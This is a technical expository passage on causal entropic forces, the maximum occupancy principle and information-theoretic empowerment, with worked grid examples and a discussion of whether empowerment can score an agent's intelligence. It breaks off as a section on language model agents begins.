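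The design of the puzzles also explains part of the outcome. The formula measures path diversity over every moving part, including parts the force does not act on, so freeing a trapped object raises the path entropy. In the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that synchronised pulling worked much better than pulling alone. The simulations had no explicit instruction to use a tool or cooperate, but the choice of what to count as part of the system helped steer the behaviour, as a reward would in other methods.

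### From adaptive behaviour to an "equation for intelligence"

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that the force might be a general, and potentially universal, model of adaptive behaviour. In this model, physical agents would compete to "consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources, and would gain the ability to adapt to whatever happens next.

Popular accounts made broader claims. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), Wissner-Gross called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In the TEDx talk *A new equation for intelligence* that November, Wissner-Gross (2013) presented the formula as F = T∇S_τ. According to a transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he compared it with E = mc² and described intelligence as a force that "acts so as to maximize future freedom of action". He also suggested that machines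 might become intelligent because they seek control of possible futures, reversing the familiar fear that they will become intelligent first and then try to take control.

Calling intelligence a force of this kind is a much stronger claim than saying that the force can produce behaviour that looks intelligent. The talk's argument for the stronger claim is that an agent can pursue a goal because the goal leads to more options later, as when someone goes through a narrow tunnel to reach open country. This explains intermediate goals well but is less convincing for final ones, such as delivering checkmate, which leaves no further moves in the game.

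The talk also promoted Entropica, software based on the same idea, as able to play Pong, direct a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal and earn money trading stocks. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, asked whether Entropica had made real money or had only done well in a simple simulation. According to the talk's narration, the stock was simulated and its price stayed within a range. Buying low and selling high works reliably if the price keeps returning to the same range, but real prices need not do so.

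Ball was responding to a critique in the *New Yorker* by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They objected, among other things, that the physics is made up, because real particles do not look ahead and move towards more varied futures. Ball replied that physicists often explore the consequences of an invented rule, and he considered this one well motivated. Davis attributed the disagreement partly to a difference between disciplines. Physicists may value a simple equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about simplicity. Ball had at first found the critique too harsh, but after watching the Entropica video he understood the critics' scepticism.

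The objection about made-up physics is strong against the claim that nature exerts this force on matter in general. It has little weight against Wissner-Gross and Freer's other proposal, that an agent calculates the force and then acts on it, because the force is then a decision rule and should be judged by whether it works.

### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen, a researcher in neurophysics, argued that the formula does not produce the reported behaviour at all. His note, *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013, in a copy dated 2018), considers systems that change in small steps according to

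x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + ξ_t,

where f represents all the ordinary forces and ξ_t is a random kick. Each step depends only on the current state, so the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, averaged over where the system might be by then. This is the rule that gave the grid's 2.96 bits.

If the kicks follow a bell curve with variance ν, one step in one dimension has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeν) bits. The ordinary forces f do not appear in this expression because they move the centre of the bell curve without changing its width. With ν = 1, every step adds 2.05 bits, so ten steps add 20.5 bits whether a pole is hanging or upright. If the noise is the same in every state, the path entropy is also the same in every state, so its gradient is zero. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) reaches the same intermediate result, that the size of random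 fluctuations determines the entropy of paths when that size is constant.

The formula used for the simulations leads to the same conclusion. Because a kick to the left is exactly as likely as an equal kick to the right, every path that begins with one can be paired with an equally probable path that begins with the other and has the same later kicks. Their contributions to the average cancel, so the force is zero.

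Making the steps ever shorter does not help, because the path entropy then diverges. Kappen notes that a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system, remains well defined and can vary from state to state. But its value depends on the reference system, and Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

Walls might still produce the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer write that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero. Kappen accepts that path entropy can vary if walls absorb whatever hits them, but says the examples explicitly use elastic collisions, in which objects bounce off. He treats a bouncing path as the mirror image of one that continues through the wall, so the bounce does not change the entropy.

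A particle in a long corridor shows the difference between bouncing paths off a wall and deleting them. Suppose the particle makes two hops, each one cell left or right with equal probability. Away from the ends, it has four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of entropy. If it starts in the leftmost cell and a hop into the wall returns it to that cell, it still has four different paths, so there is no force. But if the calculation deletes every path that crosses the wall, only the two paths that begin with a hop to the right remain. The entropy falls to 1 bit, and the force points away from the wall. The particle's movement to the centre of its box therefore makes sense only if the calculation deletes paths. Even then, as Kappen says, the behaviour would come entirely from the walls.

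The objection does not apply to the grid, because its walls make different actions have the same result. The same happens in the corridor if staying put is added as a third option. At the wall, a bounce is then indistinguishable from staying, so the entropy of one hop is 0.92 bits there and 1.58 bits elsewhere. Similarly, the grid agent's five actions have three distinguishable results in a corner, four on an edge and five inside. In Kappen's terms, the noise depends on the state. His argument therefore restricts where path entropy can distinguish one state from another, but does not make the measure useless.

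Kappen also accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, because his sum over steps no longer holds if some moving parts are unobserved. This explanation does not fit the published formula well, since the formula measures paths over all the parts. Another possible fix is to change the published definition so that it measures the variety of end states rather than of whole paths. Ordinary forces would then matter, because they can drive nearby paths apart or bring them together. On the grid, the end state after two random steps has an entropy of 3.54 bits when starting from the centre and 2.11 bits when starting from the corner.

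In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, the physicist Enrique Canessa (2013) questions whether Wissner-Gross and Freer's work came first, not whether it is valid. He compares their equations with those from a 2004 model of an elastic body and argues that the main relations had already appeared there. The equations are similar in that both sets derive a force from a gradient of entropy. But Canessa's probabilities are for a system's states, not its future paths, so the similarity does not extend to the idea of looking ahead.

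Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply to either comment, so it remains unclear whether the published formula explains the simulations. The simulations are still interesting as demonstrations.

### Models of groups and a planning algorithm

Some later researchers kept the idea of counting future paths but dropped the mechanical force. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett (2014) apply the idea to groups. They treat it as a statement of ignorance, meaning that an observer who knows nothing about what agents will do should consider all their available future paths equally likely.

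In one example, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. Each agent has a 4/5 chance of choosing door A if the four options are behind it, and a 1/5 chance if they are behind door B. Averaging over the two cases gives a 17% probability that all eight choose the same door, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin. The model predicts that groups stick together even when no member knows which choice is better.

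Mann and Garnett use a more general version to derive a rule for individuals. If A agents have chosen one option and B the other, the next agent chooses the first with probability (A + 1)/(A + B + 2), provided that neither option can lead to a complete dead end. For example, if three agents have chosen one door and one has chosen the other, the next agent chooses the first door with probability 4/6. The rule matches Weber's law, under which responses depend on proportions rather than absolute differences, and many experiments on perception support that law. The match is evidence that counting futures can describe social behaviour, but a rule for following others does not by itself measure intelligence, because it can lead a group into a bad choice as easily as a good one.

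Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, turned the idea into a planning algorithm and a definition of intelligence. Their planner simulates many copies of the system, called walkers, which take random actions up to a horizon. Each walker's score is its reward, raised to a power α, multiplied by its distance from another randomly chosen walker. Walkers in crowded or unrewarding places therefore score low and tend to jump to the positions of higher-scoring ones. The planner then favours the first action shared by the most surviving walkers. Setting α to zero removes the reward and leaves only the spread of possible futures. *Fractal AI* describes the result as an autopilot that can keep a plane flying almost indefinitely without a destination.

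Their main results use rewards. They report beating the best earlier planning algorithms on all 50 Atari games tested, while using on average 359 times fewer simulated samples per action. But their own list of scores includes four ties at the maximum score and one lower score, in Wizard of Wor, where the counter stops at 99,999. The planner had a perfect simulator of each game, so the results are good evidence that the search method is efficient, but they do not show what searching for varied futures achieves without a reward.

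The accompanying "policy IQ" compares an agent with an ideal agent, which searches each region of the future in proportion to its reward and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the entropy of the end states it leads to. An agent that searches and chooses at random has an IQ of 1, and the IQ rises without limit as an agent approaches the ideal. If one action leads to 3 bits of end-state entropy and another to 1 bit, the ideal agent takes the first only three quarters of the time. An agent that always takes the first action therefore has a lower IQ than the ideal agent, although Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester elsewhere recommend always taking it when the actions are discrete.

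### The maximum occupancy principle

The most developed successor reverses the usual relation between reward and activity. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024), the goal of behaviour is to keep producing varied actions and visiting varied states. Food and other rewards matter only because they let an agent continue. The value of a state s under a policy π is

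V(s) = E Σ γ^t [α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t)],

where H(A|s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in its current state, and H(S′|s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ discounts the future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that an entropy of this kind is the only measure that meets three conditions: rare paths count for more than common ones, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the contributions of successive stretches of a path add up.

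Causal path entropy takes the system's randomness as given, whereas here the agent chooses its own. The best policy takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp[(β H(S′|s, a) + γ E V(s′))/α],

so actions that lead to valuable states s′ are more likely, but no available action is ever ruled out completely.

On the five-by-five grid, the result depends on whether moves blocked by a wall count as available actions. If they do, an agent with β = 0 gets log₂ 5 bits per step by choosing at random, and all cells are equally good. If they do not, a corner has three actions, an edge cell four and an inner cell five. Over two undiscounted steps, there are then 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 paths from the corner and 25 from the centre. From the corner, the best policy makes the 11 paths equally likely by first staying put with probability 3/11 or moving north or east with probability 4/11 each. The corner's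 value is therefore log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits, compared with 2.96 bits for a random agent that also chooses blocked moves.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulated worlds. In one, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step used one unit of energy, each visit to food restored 10, and the agent could store up to 100. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent travelled through all four rooms, but headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that maximised food stayed near one source most of the time, and a random walker died before exploring much of the world.

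In another world, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy agent lured the cat around an obstacle, clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. The researchers gave the comparison agents enough random actions to match their average lifetimes to the occupancy agent's, so the occupancy agent's greater variety did not come from living longer.

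A cart and pole controlled by the occupancy agent behaved differently from the one in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation. The pole started above the cart, and a run ended if it tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart hit a border. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, but the occupancy agent swung it from side to side in what the researchers call dancing. Every living state offered the same five actions, and each action had a certain result, so only the end states made one position more valuable than another. The experiment's designers chose where the end states were, and that choice shaped the behaviour much as a reward would have, which resembles Kappen's point about walls.

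The principle also works in larger systems. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stabilise itself, walk and sometimes jump and spin without any reward, although its runs ended if it fell or rose too high. When food was added, the robot went directly to it if it started far away. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe their whole environment. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and what they believe about the hidden state.

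The weight β determines how much an agent values variety that it does not produce itself. In one experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time, and with β = 1 it was nearly always open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but it depends on the pet's location being part of the agent's state. A positive β can also attract an agent to useless noise. When one of the four rooms moved the agent at random regardless of its actions, agents with a larger β spent more time there, unless they looked far enough ahead to avoid the risk of running out of food. Setting β to zero removes this attraction but still counts actions that have no effect, such as blocked moves in the grid. Empowerment, unlike either setting, measures how many different outcomes an agent can deliberately bring about.

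## Empowerment as the number of outcomes an agent can bring about

Suppose an agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out and then reads its sensor once. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues defined the agent's n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the sequence to that reading:

E = max I(A₁A₂…Aₙ; Sₙ).

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. The effects of actions depend on where the agent starts, so each starting state has its own empowerment.

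An agent that seeks empowerment uses the maximising probabilities only to calculate a value for each state it might move to next. It then takes the action that leads to the state with the highest value.

### Counting outcomes in a deterministic world

If every sequence of actions leads to one certain reading, H(S|A) is zero, so the mutual information H(S) − H(S|A) equals H(S). This is largest when the agent makes all the readings it can reach equally likely, so an agent that can reach N readings has an empowerment of log₂ N. On an endless grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which is 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five.

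In the five-by-five grid, walls put some of those cells out of reach.

| Starting cell | One step (bits) | Cells within two steps | Two steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (1,1) | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Edge, next to the corner (2,1) | 2.00 | 8 | 3.00 |
| Middle of an edge (3,1) | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Inside, diagonal to the corner (2,2) | 2.32 | 11 | 3.46 |
| Inside, next to the centre (3,2) | 2.32 | 12 | 3.58 |
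| Centre (3,3) | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |

Path entropy ranks the cells in the same order as empowerment, but it depends on the number of routes rather than the number of cells they reach. From the centre, 25 two-step routes lead to only 13 cells, because going north and then east ends in the same place as going east and then north. Empowerment at the centre also exceeds the 3.54 bits of end-state entropy that random actions produce there. Five of the 25 sequences return to the centre, so a random agent finishes there a fifth of the time. The maximising mixture reduces that share to one thirteenth, the same as for every other reachable cell.

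### Control and noise

The two measures differ when the world contains chance events. Suppose wind carries an agent from the centre to one of the 25 cells at random, whatever the agent does. The one-step path entropy doubles from 2.32 to 4.64 bits, but empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore have no reason to enter the random room that attracted some of the occupancy agents.

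*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the difference by writing the mutual information as H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s), where s is the present state and S′ the next one. The first term is large when the agent can reach a diverse set of states. The second is large when the results of its actions are unpredictable. Noise can increase both terms, but the subtraction leaves only the variety that the agent's choices explain.

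For example, an agent stands in front of a closed door that sticks, and can either push or wait. Waiting leaves the door closed, and pushing opens it half the time. The agent then looks at the door.

| Chance that the agent pushes | Uncertainty about the door (bits) | Uncertainty once the action is known (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
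| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The outcome is most uncertain when the agent always pushes, but all of that uncertainty comes from the door. The agent's influence on the outcome is greatest when it pushes 40% of the time, and that maximum, 0.32 bits, is its empowerment. If the door always opened when pushed, the agent's empowerment would be 1 bit.

Equal probabilities come close to the maximum in this example, but they can fall far short of it in others. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent chooses among them with equal probability, its actions and outcomes share only about 0.08 bits of information, as though it had almost no choice. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two results. The gap can widen as the horizon grows.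 In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts with two distinguishable options, and most longer sequences of actions lead to a state it cannot leave. With random choices, the effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, while the number calculated from empowerment stays at 2.

### Horizon, sensor and feedback

Whoever applies the definition must make several choices, including the horizon and what the sensor records, and each can change which state scores best. With a horizon of one step, the nine inner cells of the grid tie for the highest score. With four steps, the centre reaches all 25 cells and has 4.64 bits, while a corner reaches 15 and has 3.91. With eight steps, every cell can reach every other, so all of them have 4.64 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because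 an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. The measure also fails to distinguish between cells if the sensor records too much. With two steps, for example, a sensor that also stored every action the agent had taken would give a different reading for each of the 25 action sequences, so a corner would score as high as the centre.

A sensor that records little can reverse the order. Suppose it registers only whether the agent is in the south-west corner. The centre is four steps from that corner, so an agent starting there always gets the reading "no" after two steps, and its empowerment is zero. An agent starting in the corner can stay or leave, so it has 1 bit. A sensor with two possible readings limits empowerment to 1 bit, however many actions the agent has. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a one-bit display with this limit.

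Klyubin and colleagues showed the same dependence by placing a box on an endless grid. Without a box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent senses the box. If the agent can push the box and senses its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits close to the box, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but does not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent can change the world in the same ways in the last two cases, so the pushable box raises empowerment only when the agent senses it.

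The remaining choices concern what the agent knows and when. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, but the wiring is equally likely to make "up" turn it on or off. If the agent does not know the wiring, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on whichever way the agent sets the switch, so the agent's empowerment is zero. If the agent knows the wiring, its empowerment is 1 bit. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. An agent with false beliefs can therefore overestimate or underestimate its control.

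The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. With the lamp, no fixed sequence helps an agent that does not know the wiring. An agent that can respond to what it sees can guarantee either result by flipping the switch, looking at the lamp and flipping it back if necessary, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would make empowerment much harder to compute. Recent work often includes it anyway. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything observed so far and counts information about the whole series of states, not only the last one. Values from the open-loop and feedback versions are not directly comparable.

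### Calculating empowerment

When chance is involved, the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm of 1972, which improves the action probabilities step by step:

1. Give all action sequences equal probability.
2. For each sequence a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)], which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average over all sequences.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
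4. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

For the sticking door, d starts at 0.415 for waiting and 0.208 for pushing, because waiting always leaves the door closed, while pushing only sometimes opens it. The chance of pushing falls from 0.5 to 0.464, then to 0.441, and approaches 0.4. The mutual information rises from 0.311 to 0.317, then to 0.320, and approaches 0.322. At every step, the true capacity lies between the average d and the largest d, so the program's error is at most the difference between them.

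The algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In the version by Jung and colleagues, the work in each round grows with the square of that number. With five actions, there are about 10 million pairs of sequences for a horizon of five and about 95 trillion for a horizon of ten. In a deterministic grid, a program can avoid this by marking the reachable cells one step at a time, but this doesn't work when there is noise. Salge and colleagues describe a method that saves work by keeping only the few sequences that contribute most and extending those. Discarding sequences can only lower the capacity, so the result is a lower bound.

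In a continuous world, an agent that could set a position with unlimited precision and read it back exactly would have infinite empowerment, because it could store an endless string of digits in that position. Every method for continuous worlds therefore has to limit precision, and the limit affects the empowerment value.

The simplest way to handle continuous readings is to divide their range into bins, but this can make equivalent places appear to offer different numbers of options. If a program rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that can move 0.2 either way appears to have two options at 1.5 but only one at 1.0. Jung and colleagues avoid bins by sampling possible outcomes of each action sequence and calculating how likely every other sequence was to produce them. Their method requires a model of the noise, for which they use bell curves, and the resulting estimate may be too high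 or too low.

A faster approximation assumes that an action's effect is proportional to its size, that the noise follows a bell curve and that the agent has limited power for its actions. The problem then separates into independent directions of influence. A direction with gain g that receives power P contributes ½ log₂(1 + gP) bits. The agent gives power to the direction with the highest gain until extra power would add as many bits in the next direction, a rule known as water-filling.

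The power limit can determine which state has higher empowerment. For example, the two directions might have gains of 4 and 1 in state X, and 2.5 each in state Y.

| State | Empowerment with power 0.75 (bits) | Empowerment with power 2.75 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Y | 0.95 | 2.15 |

Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, an agent seeking empowerment swung the pendulum up and held it there. With a stronger motor, the hanging position became a local peak of empowerment, and the pendulum stayed down. The approximation gives the exact capacity of the simplified system, which can be higher or lower than the real system's capacity.

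Variational methods replace the exact calculation with a guessing task. An agent carries out a skill, such as "go left", chosen at random from a set. A second program sees only the result and guesses which skill the agent used. With eight equally likely skills, the second program scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it always gives the correct skill a probability of 1, and log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.125) = 2 bits if it always gives it a probability of one half. The average score cannot exceed the mutual information between skill and result, which cannot exceed the capacity. The score is therefore a lower bound on empowerment, apart from errors in estimating the average. A low score may mean that a state offers few options, or only that the programs have not yet learned to use or recognise them.

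### Mazes, taxis and poles

In the first experiments, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. With a horizon of five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, so local information gave some indication of a cell's position in the whole maze. This depends on the maze being similar throughout, since a large open hall just beyond a short horizon does not affect the calculation.

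Jung and colleagues used a five-by-five grid in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The taxi has six actions, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment was generally highest in the middle of the grid and lowest in the corners, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination. The taxi has an extra way to change the world in both places. Both are also subgoals of the task, although the calculation includes no reward for deliveries. As in the box example, the result depends on what the state description includes, in this case the passenger.

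Pole balancing tests whether empowerment can be used to control behaviour as well as to rate positions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a pole hinged to a cart. At each step, the agent pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Its sensor measured only the angle of the pole, in 101 bins. The program calculated the empowerment of each possible next state from the effects of all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, and the agent chose the push with the higher expected empowerment. The agent balanced the pole, although the program contained no instruction to do so.

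Empowerment was up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole leaned to one side while swinging back up than when it stood upright, but the agent could not reach such states by its own actions and stay in them. The set-up also favoured balancing, because a pole that tilted too far fell onto the cart whatever the agent did, which reduced empowerment to zero. Falling therefore acted much like death, just as walls and end states shaped behaviour in the experiments on path entropy and occupancy.

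### Learning in larger worlds

These calculations relied on small worlds or accurate models. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a variational method to larger worlds. Their system trains two policies. The first learns a varied set of skills, which provides an estimate of how many different things the agent can do from a given state. The second learns to move to states where that estimate is high. In each training episode, the agent follows the second policy, then carries out a random skill from the state it reaches.

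One test used a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When the estimate covered all 42 variables, including joint angles and positions, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When the estimate covered only the ball's position, with the same body and arena, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. Agents trained to seek empowerment with two earlier methods mostly failed to reach either place.

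The researchers also tested the system in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier method for exploring without game rewards unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, it also built shelters against enemies. An agent rewarded only for survival did not learn the more complex crafting.

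This is good evidence that seeking empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a fairly rich world, but the designers had to choose which outcomes counted. They measured empowerment over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because otherwise the agent would have valued skills such as lowering its own health. This choice already directed the agent towards gathering things. High estimates of empowerment can also be misleading. When the estimate covered all of the ant's variables, a stricter version of the method produced high values from tiny movements that achieved nothing. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured behaviour directly, for example by the ant's distance from the ball.

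Psychologists have also proposed empowerment as an account of human exploration. Ji and colleagues cite work that uses it to explain how children explore, including Aly Lidayan and colleagues' 2025 comparison of people and artificial agents in open worlds.

### Several agents at once

When agents share a world, one agent's actions can disturb the results of another's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the actions of other agents as noise in each agent's channel. The program applies water-filling to one agent after another until none can increase its empowerment by changing its own action probabilities. Like the single-agent version, it assumes proportional effects and bell-curve noise.

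The first simulation joined two pendulums at their tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent controlled the torque at its own hinge and sensed its own angle. When each agent maximised its own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to hold its pendulum upright and restrict the other through the tendon. If the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could end up upright, although each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would. When one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could get its pendulum upright with motors too weak to do it alone.

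The second simulation was of a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards the average direction of their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up heading the same way. When each agent also steered to maximise control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a related 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, and the flock stayed together and aligned. Shah and colleagues say that what the agents sense is important, which is consistent with the single-agent results. But the models also differ in the agents' actions and the methods of calculation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor.

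### What the originators claimed

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues hypothesised that a single local measure could help many kinds of organisms survive when evolution provides too little feedback to prepare them for every situation, and they proposed empowerment as a candidate. In 2008, they wrote that organisms were unlikely to calculate empowerment directly, and that evolution might instead produce drives, such as hunger, that have a similar effect. Salge and colleagues later hypothesised that empowerment could also give AI systems a motivation that helps with many goals, and connected this with the aim of building general AI. They wrote that existing work was not yet conclusive for any of these hypotheses.

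They also acknowledged two limits. An agent that maximises empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options. If the task is to make the pole fall to the right, balancing it is the wrong behaviour. The 2008 paper argues that an upright pole is still a good place to start, because an agent can easily let it fall but cannot raise it again. Empowerment also does not reward learning, so an agent that already has many options has no reason to explore, however little it knows about the rest of its world.

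None of these claims makes empowerment a score for intelligence, and its definition makes it hard to read as one. Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment without considering how the agent actually behaves, which they compare to removing its controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. A grandmaster and a beginner who face the same chess position and opponent have the same objective empowerment, because they can make the same moves and see the same results.

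## Turning a measure of situations into a measure of agents

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, so it cannot by itself score how an agent acts. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a different small room that it can never leave. One room contains a prize, and a card in the hall gives that room's number. One-step empowerment in the hall is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, because the agent can stay or enter any of the eight rooms. In a small room it is 0.

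Four agents have one turn each. The expert reads the card and enters the right room. The strong fool ignores the card and picks one of the nine moves at random. The hoarder stays in the hall because going through any door would reduce its options. The paralysed genius has read the card but cannot move. In the hall, the expert, the fool and the hoarder all have 3.17 bits of empowerment, and the genius has 0.

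*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, "not meant to score a particular controller implementation", and does not use it to rank agents like these. It also proposes empowerment per joule, which divides the information by the expected energy use of the actions. If that energy includes computing, the agent's design does affect the result, but a fool that computes very little could outscore an expert that computes much more.

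Universal intelligence, Υ, avoids the problem because it scores the agent's policy. If the prize is worth a reward of 1, the expert has a value of 1 in the hall, the fool has 1/9, and the hoarder and the genius have 0. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment determines what each action does, so strength and paralysis are features of the environment. The genius's 0 is not evidence of low intelligence, because every policy would get 0 in an environment where actions had no effect, and the genius's policy might do very well in other environments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly separates intelligence from "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. For example, even a highly intelligent person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances.

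### Three ways to score the agent

A tester could try to turn empowerment into a score for an agent by measuring the empowerment of the state it moves to, the change in its empowerment, or the information that the action it actually takes carries about the outcome. The table gives these scores in bits, along with each agent's chance of getting the prize.

| Agent | Empowerment after the move | Change in empowerment | Information from action to outcome | Chance of the prize |
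|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | −3.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong fool | 0.35 | −2.82 | 3.17 | 0.11 |
| Hoarder | 3.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paralysed genius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring agents by where they go ranks the hoarder first. Moving towards states with many options can take skill, as balancing a pole or making tools in Crafter does, but the hoarder starts in such a state and only has to stay there. The expert scores 0 because getting the prize uses up its options, as finishing a task often does. A tester could stop counting once an agent had reached its goal, but would then need to know what the goal was.

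Measuring the change in empowerment gives the hoarder no credit for its starting position. However, the changes over several steps add up to the final empowerment minus the initial empowerment, so someone who builds up a fortune and spends it all on a hospital has gained nothing. The change can also come from luck. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, note that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, whoever filled it. A tester could subtract whatever a passive agent would have gained in the same place, which would remove the credit for luck but not the penalty for spending. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain would adjust for different bodies, but the genius's score would be undefined because both numbers would be zero.

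The information carried by an agent's actual actions looks like a more promising measure. Abel and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over a set of agents. If the set contains only one agent, the formula gives this information for that agent. It cannot exceed the empowerment of the agent's situation, so dividing it by that empowerment gives the share of the available control that the agent uses.

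The difficulty is that random behaviour in a strong body gets the highest score, because actions carry information only if they vary. Anyone who knows what is on the card can predict the expert's move, so the move adds no information. Even if the tester leaves the card out of the description of the situation, the expert's move carries only 3 bits, compared with 3.17 for the fool's.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives a similar example with two states. In one state the agent's action determines the next state, and in the other it has no effect. In the state where the agent has control, the policy whose actions carry the most information stays with probability 2/3 and leaves with probability 1/3. A policy that always stayed there would score 0 bits, even though it would control its future completely.

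Abel and colleagues also define plasticity, the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. In the hall, the expert has 3 bits of plasticity and the other three agents have none, so this measure distinguishes the expert from them. But an agent that always entered the room next to the right one would also have 3 bits, and it would never get the prize. An agent can also score high on plasticity by reacting to noise. When Lucas and Precup trained an agent to maximise plasticity in a world with one orderly room and one where every action led to a random place, the agent headed for the random room.

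Combining empowerment and plasticity is not simple either. Abel and colleagues prove that the information an agent and its environment exchange splits into a flow in each direction, and that empowerment and plasticity can be in tension. In the two-state example, the policy that Lucas and Precup trained for plasticity ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of information from actions to states. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system counts as an agent only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero, but this condition would not measure how intelligent the agent is.

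### A test on language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tested a score of this kind on language model agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They hypothesized that empowerment is a proxy for general capability, so agents with more of it should earn more reward on average across many different goals. If this is right, testers could compare agents without writing tasks and marking the results.

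They call their quantity effective empowerment:

E(π) = E[I(a_t; s\* | s_t)].

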